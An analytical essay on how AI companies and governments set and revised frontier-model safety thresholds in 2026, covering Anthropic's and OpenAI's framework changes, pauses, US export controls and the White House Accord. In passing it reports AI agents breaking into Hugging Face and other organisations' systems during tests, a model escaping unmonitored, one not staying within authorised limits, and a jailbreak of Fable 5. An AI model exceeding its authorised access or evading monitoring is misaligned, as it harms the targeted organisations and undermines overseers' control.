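The proviso is a test of marginal risk. It is sensible if the rival's model gives attackers everything OpenAI's would. But OpenAI has to judge how dangerous the rival's model is, usually with less access to it than to its own, and how much its own release would add to the danger. Both judgements depend on capability measurements that experts dispute, and OpenAI would be making them while losing customers to a competitor.

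The Decoder notes that the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new security section hard to evaluate because it mostly lists principles such as "Zero Trust" and gives the public little information about what the company does. Outsiders who can't see whether OpenAI meets its existing requirements will also struggle to see when it adjusts them.

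#### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites this incident and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical as signs of growing risk. The same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The company has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing they need.

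OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December, but it has changed its practices. In November it described training frontier models with no live internet access, monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools, and preparing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. For now, outsiders have to compare its conduct with a framework from April 2025 and a series of blog posts.

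#### What moved

| Revision | Change | Part of the threshold | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A written case replaces tests fixed in advance | Test | Mixed |
| | Longer interval between full assessments | Test | Looser |
| | Self-replication prompts more testing instead of safeguards | Consequence | Looser |
| | New threshold for AI research | Line | Stricter |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Consequence | Looser |
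| Anthropic, February 2026 | No implied pause, and the strongest safeguards become recommendations | Consequence | Looser |
| | The threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher disappears | Line | Looser |
| | Board and Trust must approve decisions that rely on rivals' risk | Decider | Stricter |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion removed | Line | Looser |
| | High models allowed with sufficient safeguards | Consequence | Looser |
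| | Requirements adjustable after a rival's release | Consequence | Looser |
| OpenAI, since August 2026 | Mandatory monitoring of the most capable training runs | Consequence | Stricter |

Companies have mostly loosened what they commit to do once a model is judged dangerous. Anthropic, for example, ended its pledge to pause, a change that would not show up in a comparison of how companies define a dangerous model.

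### The argument for conditional commitments

Anthropic's defence of version 3.0 and OpenAI's rival clause rest on similar reasoning, although Anthropic has spelled it out more fully. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger to society depends on all AI developers together.
2. If one developer pauses, its rivals will carry on much as before.
3. A careful developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and to influence the others.
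4. A developer can find out how careful its rivals are.

So a company should promise expensive safeguards only on condition that its rivals adopt them too.

#### Does the danger depend on everyone?

Withholding one model hardly matters where an attacker can choose among others that are equally capable. But some dangers come from a particular company's models. The breach of Hugging Face involved OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during separate tests. Either company could have prevented its incidents by stopping its tests, whatever its rivals did.

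For dangers of this kind, a company that pauses alone reduces the total risk unless its pause makes its rivals more dangerous. Suppose a careful company's models create a 0.4% chance of catastrophe each year, and three careless rivals create 1.2% each, for a total of about 4%. If the careful company pauses, the total falls to about 3.6%. The pause raises the total only if the rivals' combined risk then grows by more than a ninth. That could happen if the careful company's customers moved to them, or if they stopped copying its safeguards. Anthropic believes something like this would happen, but it has not published an estimate of how large the effect would be.

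#### Do rivals carry on?

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic kept releasing new models in the months before its own pause. Anthropic then paused some releases at the end of November, so rivals may follow one company's pause after a delay, especially if the same incidents worry them.

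The premise that one company's pause would not slow its rivals is less convincing for a company in first place than for one in third. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that a company in the lead "also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that pauses should slow its rivals somewhat, because they lose the competitor they are chasing.

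#### Does falling behind harm safety?

A long pause would prevent a company from doing some kinds of research, because it would no longer have any of the most capable models to study. A short pause can allow more research. Anthropic used its delay in November to move technical staff to safety and security work.

The claim about influence is harder to assess. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices help a company recruit, so rivals copy them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and that the effect is stronger for the leading company but doesn't disappear for the others. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, which is not worth it if the industry's best safety practices are still inadequate. Williams and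 Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning and could have spurred others to act.

#### Can a company tell what its rivals are doing?

Conditional promises depend heavily on this premise, which the companies doubt. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* complains that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs have comparable standards.

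Anthropic's policy requires it to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, in two situations. It must delay if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. It must also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, until its own safeguards are at least as good. If four companies are about equally advanced but only three have excellent safeguards, neither rule applies to those three. The same is true if nobody can check the fourth company's safeguards, because the second rule requires strong evidence about every competitor.

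Williams and Freund point out that before 2026, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do well or if it has a clear lead. So when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, it now keeps the weaker safeguards, whereas before it would have kept the strong ones.

The argument is therefore a good reason for companies to seek binding rules and ways to check on each other, but a much weaker reason to relax a promise before those exist. Williams and Freund make a similar criticism, that Anthropic's own logic means it should push harder for regulation.

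### Telling commercial pressure from learning

Outsiders can't see why a company changed a threshold, but they can check four things for signs of commercial pressure. The first is timing. A change made just before the old rule would have delayed a launch looks suspicious, although staff also tend to find a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it. The second is direction, since a company that is learning should sometimes find that its rules were too loose. The third is whether the company can cite new evidence that would persuade someone with no stake in the launch. The fourth is whether people who gain nothing from the change reviewed it before it took effect, which would give commercial pressure less chance to shape it.

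| | Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Eight days before the standard first applied | Weeks after the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had struggled to place below its higher thresholds |
| Direction | Looser | Looser on future safeguards, stricter on reporting |
| New evidence cited | None, only an argument about likely threats | Two and a half years of experience, an inconclusive laboratory trial and RAND's report |
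| Outside review beforehand | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The May 2025 change looks more like a response to an approaching deadline than to a new discovery. Anthropic could have made the same argument about insiders at any time since it wrote the standard, but it did so in the week before it would have had to meet the stricter version. This doesn't prove that the argument was wrong or that Anthropic couldn't have met the old wording. But if the company had published its reasoning months earlier, or had asked an independent security expert to endorse it, outsiders would have had much less reason for suspicion.

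Version 3.0 is a harder case, because much of what Anthropic says it learned was about commercial and political pressure. Its experience with ambiguous tests is real evidence about thresholds, but ambiguity justifies better tests or more caution at least as well as it justifies dropping a pause. The decisive reasons were that strong safeguards cost too much for one company and that governments had not required them of everyone. Anthropic openly gave competition as its motive for the change. Whether the change was justified depends mostly on whether rivals would have made a pause pointless, which Anthropic could only forecast.

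### The pauses of 2026

Companies sometimes delayed their own models in 2026 despite commercial pressure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant for deployment, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, along with much of its research on Astra and cyber capabilities. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it later said it did "at a real competitive cost".

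OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November OpenAI cited the decision as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, so even a perfect measurement of its hacking ability might not have revealed it.

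Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after Claude models got into other systems during tests. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company also postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, and began waiting 14 days before using newly trained models for AI research. He called the delays costly and said no security or safety problem had prompted the postponement.

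These decisions are strong evidence that companies will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence about thresholds. Most followed embarrassing incidents while American and European regulators were paying attention, so caution also protected the companies' reputations. Each company also chose when to stop and resume. The August pause on Astra has the clearest link to a written rule, since OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

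Anthropic's pause also complicates its case for version 3.0. The company had dropped its pledge because pausing alone might be futile and damaging, and nine months later it paused alone. A six-week delay is much easier to survive than an open-ended one, but it shows that Anthropic had options between full speed and irrelevance. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, and its shares rose on news of the delay, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have valued the caution or just expected the delay to be short, and one movement in a share price isn't enough to tell which.

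Before the November pause, Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, including strict biology filters, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Zvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of these choices.

### Proposals to slow down together

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei tried to address the problem of acting alone. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others and has begun working with them.

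Conditional promises give a company no way to learn whether the others are keeping theirs. Embedded evaluators could provide one, but only if they were allowed to report what they find, at least to a regulator or to evaluators elsewhere. Amodei still rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable. In his November essay he outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI research by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

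OpenAI made its own proposal within hours of that essay. The company wants the industry to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to require each developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient before crossing one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

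OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations to decide when a model has reached a threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but nobody outside the company can check them because it calculated them with internal code.

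## The United States government's release limits of 2026 and political pressure

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to postpone the public launch of a third. It never stated how capable a model had to be before the government would intervene. On 2 June President Trump had ordered officials to work out a threshold for such models, but they had until August.

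### What the June order allows

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By early May the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

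Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build the classified cyber test, work out the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and design the voluntary review process with AI developers.

The text printed in the Federal Register leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, after consultation with other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding which models have reached it, or both. The NSA also helps to build the test, so one agency has a large say in what is measured, where the threshold is set and which models have reached it.

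The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not become a covered frontier model under the order.

The government's 30 days of access come before a staged release to "other trusted partners", not before the public launch. If a company planned to give partners access on 1 September and launch publicly on 1 October, the government could have the model from 2 August. The order does not provide for delaying the October launch.

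Developers and officials are supposed to choose the trusted partners together, but Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration. The White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, partly on national security grounds. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced it would expand access from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

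#### The bar on mandatory licensing

Section 3 of the order, which sets up the review process, ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a licence without authority from Congress.

The promise is also limited to Section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws and states that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court. A department could therefore hold back a model under another law without breaking the order, and the developer could not sue to enforce the promise.

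### From 90 days to 30

Industry pressure had changed the order before Trump signed it. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made pre-release vetting mandatory. By late May the vetting had become voluntary, with a 90-day window for government access, and the White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony.

Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the Trump administration cancelled the ceremony for its AI executive order after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

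Sacks's remark was about who supported the draft, not how long a review needs to take. The order Trump signed about a week later was nearly identical to the draft, except that it shortened the window to 30 days. Mondaq calls this the most significant change and reads it as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

A 30-day window contains about 21 business days, just over the minimum of 20 that an independent assessment often needs. The government could finish one assessment but would have almost no time left to request changes and test them. A 90-day window would have allowed a second round.

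### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it came with safeguards to stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5.

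| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the department's letter |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government over the controls |
| 26 June | The department lets a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 |
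| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to both models |

The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide.

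#### The reasons given

The letter did not explain the government's security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that could get Fable 5 to help with tasks such as finding software flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

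The controls did not address this concern well. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can, but the letter restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 with the weakness unfixed. A jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards also doesn't explain why the government restricted Mythos 5.

The legal tool may explain the poor fit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Sending a notice is much faster than writing a rule for the whole industry, and the department did not have to give the public explanation that usually accompanies a rule.

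The department relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the department restricted nationals of every foreign country, and it didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Harvard Law Review doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government's best reply is probably that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers, a form of the distillation described earlier. But the export rules exempt compiled programs from the relevant restriction,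 even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. China's draft export rules that October also left out API access.

#### What Anthropic agreed to

On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the department had withdrawn the controls after evaluating "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods ending up with the wrong user.

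In a letter to Anthropic seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the decision to several promises. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that the company also strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse. According to DW, the earlier partial release went to a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

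No official publicly stated a capability threshold during these 18 days. The letter named two models but gave no test score or description of what a model must be able to do. Anthropic got them back by changing safeguards and making promises. If capability alone had been the problem, the models would presumably still have been too capable on 30 June. The department seems to have judged the risk that remained after safeguards, but it didn't say how much risk was too much. Another company with an equally capable model could not have told from the published documents whether its model would also be restricted.

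### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and that the officials had asked for the limited release.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began his post about the launch with "Bad news". In the passage quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he complained that the company had planned an open launch, and he promised general availability as soon as possible. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, also cites an Axios report of 8 July that officials had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

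This request went beyond the process in the June order, which provides for government access before trusted partners receive a model. Here the partners already had the model, and officials were influencing when everyone else would get it. The classified test and the voluntary framework weren't due until August, so OpenAI could not have known which threshold its model was supposed to be above. METR could not get a robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

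The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued the same day that the order had in effect created an involuntary licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion, reasoning that OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two newest models and knew what might happen if it refused.

I think "licensing" accurately describes the pressure on OpenAI, but it is misleading about the procedure. Someone applying for an ordinary licence can find out the conditions and can often appeal a refusal. OpenAI had to satisfy officials without being able to do either. It could still legally have said no to them, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had.

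### The framework that the White House kept private

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not say what the document contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff presented the framework to invited companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details.

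Even those companies did not get to keep a copy of the final text. They had sent back edits on an earlier draft, but officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they were largely relying on memory (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September). Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended.

#### What the reports say is in it

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person familiar with it told Axios that the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they were making such a model.

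According to the same report, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, limit which employees can use it, and log everyone who does. Officials from several parts of the government would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. Testing a near-final model makes the results more relevant, since late changes can alter what a model does, but it also means that any serious problem will emerge just before the planned launch.

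This definition differs from the threshold in the June order, which was to come from a classified cyber test. "State-of-the-art" is a comparison with other models, so a model could stop meeting the definition when rivals overtake it, as can happen under DeepSeek's policy and China's draft rules. It isn't clear how the classified test relates to this definition. Perhaps officials use it to decide whether a model poses a national security risk, in which case the threshold may be quite precise but known only to people with clearance.

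The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. The framework could cover a model offered through an API but would not cover the same model if the company published its weights, even though that is the one kind of release nobody can undo. DeepSeek's policy, by contrast, requires more testing before an open release. The White House can reasonably say that nobody can restrict weights already on the internet, but a review before release would avoid that problem.

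#### The case for secrecy

There is good reason to classify the tasks in a hacking test. If they became public, developers could train their models on them, and attackers might learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model, the criteria for choosing partners or the rules for handling disputes. Older export controls kept the assessment methods secret and published the thresholds.

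The White House declined to tell Axios why it was keeping its AI framework secret. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that even allied governments didn't know whether they could qualify as trusted partners. Semafor found that companies worried firms outside the meeting would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Stan argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, and notes that officials largely left out open-source developers. Those developers may not mind much if the framework exempts their models, but they can judge that only from leaked accounts.

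People on both the left and the right demanded that the framework be published. Fortune (2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Conner found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

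### The Accord and the turn to self-policing

By September, the Hugging Face breach and Astra's Critical rating had given the government more reason to worry about frontier models than it had in June. The August framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents like the breach.

The White House responded with a lighter measure. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the Accord, each company promises to have four layers of protection, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

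1. Controls during training and deployment that track risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from getting into systems without permission.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor who assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

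The Accord covers more dangers than the June order, because it includes biology and chemistry. But its four layers set no level of capability or risk at which a company must hold a model back. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works even if the company releases a model that the monitoring has shown to be dangerous. The Accord also has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

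On the same day, Trump ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications and non-statutory documents, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A federal definition of the new term was due in late November. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, and such a definition could one day serve as a threshold. But when the term replaces "artificial intelligence", it covers spam filters as well as Astra, so it can't be used to single out dangerous models.

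In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. He has opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors. An FTC case could punish a company for misleading customers about safety, but it is a slow and indirect way to control which models companies release.

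### Why the government acted, and why it relented

#### Alarm about hacking

Alarm best explains the turn towards testing in the spring. The new agreements and the June order both came within two months of Mythos Preview, and the order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity, the danger that Mythos had made vivid. Officials were as alarmed as the public, since they had been discussing pre-release vetting with the companies for months.

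Public anxiety explains the later decisions less well. It grew after the Hugging Face breach in July, and if it had been driving policy, the White House should have become stricter in the autumn. Crowell & Moring observes that the White House instead seemed to go "in the other direction" with the Accord.

#### Lobbying

There is fairly direct evidence that lobbying influenced the changes to the order. The White House cancelled the ceremony right after the overnight campaign, and the access window in the revised order was a third of its former length. Trump's explanation was that he didn't want to slow the race with China, an argument opponents of regulation often make.

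There is only circumstantial evidence that lobbying led to the exemption of open models. Nvidia's staff attended the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Axios reports these contacts but not what Huang asked for. Lobbying by the leading developers can't explain the June restrictions, because Anthropic and OpenAI lost customers as a result of them.

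#### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February over the terms on which the military could use its models. In March the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued to overturn it. Three months later, another department used an unprecedented export control against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress considers this history a reason not to give the administration the benefit of the doubt.

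The treatment of OpenAI is evidence against a political motive. OpenAI had signed a contract to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, but officials still held back its model two weeks after Anthropic's. They sent OpenAI a request rather than an order, but a request was enough to keep GPT-5.6 from the public because it had not yet been released, whereas Fable 5 had been available for three days. The quarrel with Anthropic may have made officials quicker to compel the company, but no published document shows that it did. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

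#### Safeguards and bargaining

Officially, the government lifted the controls because of Anthropic's new safeguards, and the timing supports this explanation. The government had objected to a jailbreak that bypassed the old safeguards, Anthropic strengthened them, and Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented". However, the government has not published a test showing that the jailbreak worked against the old safeguards and fails against the new ones.

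Bargaining explains, as the safeguards do not, why Anthropic also promised to work with the government on protocols for assessing future models, which did not make Fable 5 any safer on 1 July. When Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, four days before lifting them, he wrote of "significant progress" in the talks. The government also had a reason to settle, because the lawsuit of 23 June could have led a judge to rule on the government's uncertain legal theory.

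I suspect both explanations are right, but which one had more influence matters a lot to other developers. They can prepare for a demand for better safeguards by testing their own, but they can't easily prepare for a negotiation in which officials may ask for something unrelated to the model's danger.

### Who could block a model

The 2026 arrangements and one proposal to replace them differ in who can hold back a model and what they must show before doing so.

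| Arrangement | Who can hold back a model | What they must show | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Only the developer | Nothing. The classified test determines which models qualify for review | The developer can decline to take part |
| Export-control letter | The Commerce Department | A national security ground, which it did not detail in June | A court, if someone sues |
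| White House Accord | The company itself, with a board committee that can enforce repairs | No set level of capability or risk | An outside auditor |
| Center for American Progress' proposal | The executive branch, temporarily | Criteria for Congress to write | Mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress |

Of the three existing arrangements, only the export-control letter lets the government stop a release against a company's wishes. It also has the weakest connection to any measurement of the model. The classified test does require somebody to run a model and record the results, but the outcome has no binding consequence.

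Several bills would give the government clearer powers. Fortune reports that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, co-sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, would put oversight of frontier models into a civilian-led federal framework. This would mainly change who decides, since the June order gives the NSA the central role. The Center for American Progress describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the dangers of frontier models and the president's unchecked power over them.

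The speed limits in Anthropic's proposed legislation concern a different quantity, AI's role in its own development. A model within those limits might still be highly capable of hacking, so Congress would need a separate threshold for the danger that prompted the June order.

A civilian agency would also need people who can test models, and the government's main civilian testing unit is struggling. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress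 the unit's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it money and attention.

Congress would still have to decide how strong the evidence must be before the government can block a model. Requiring proof of danger would let developers release almost any model on which the tests were inconclusive, while accepting an unexplained concern, as happened on 12 June, would let officials block almost any model they liked. A temporary power could fall between these extremes. For example, officials could stop a release for 30 days on reasonable suspicion, but would have to show a court their test results if they wanted longer. This would have covered all 18 days of the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the government would have had to name the danger it suspected.

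## How regulators justify changing a threshold

A regulator needs legal authority to change a threshold and often has to give reasons that a court or a parliament can examine, whereas a company can change its own by publishing a new version of its framework. American officials face little of this scrutiny over AI thresholds, because legislatures, presidents and export-control offices set most of them.

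### Who can move the line

#### The European Union

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a measure it takes under a power delegated by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep it in line with the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible grounds. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. Either Parliament or the Council can then veto the change within three months, extendable to six.

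The Commission does not appear to have used this power, as the text in force on 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments in September 2025 on plans for an update, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 sets no date for a review, so the Commission largely decides for itself when a change is necessary.

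#### California

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the legislature can amend them. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that the department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult academics, companies and open-source developers. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a safeguard against scope creep, since more developers will cross 10²⁶ operations as computing gets cheaper.

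The statute also directs the department to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training a model and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets all three criteria fairly well. The department could therefore have good statutory grounds for keeping compute in the definition even if it concluded that compute had become a poor indicator of danger.

#### The American diffusion rule

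In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI diffusion rule. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model.

This exemption tied the threshold to the best open-weight model. If an open-weight model overtook a closed model that needed a licence, the closed model's weights would no longer need one, and no official would have to approve the change. BIS reasoned sensibly that a licence can't keep a capability from a foreign buyer who can download something better. But the control would have loosened every time open models improved, however dangerous they had become. DeepSeek's lowest risk level works in much the same way.

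Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date and the deadline for public comments, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would replace it later.

#### China's Announcement 48

China began enforcing a reporting duty before it had settled what the duty covered. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry published Announcement 48 (商务部, 2026), which invited comments until 15 November on adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export-control list. From 16 October, exporters had to register any transfer of these technologies, including transfers already under way. The duty lasts until the revised list takes effect.

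A company must register before it sells one of the technologies abroad or licenses it for foreign use, or when a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value on the form. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision of the list that included interim registration, and suggests the government wants better data before it decides what to license. The ministry gave a similar explanation, reproduced by IT之家, saying it wanted to learn how much demand there was for these exports and guard against risks in the meantime.

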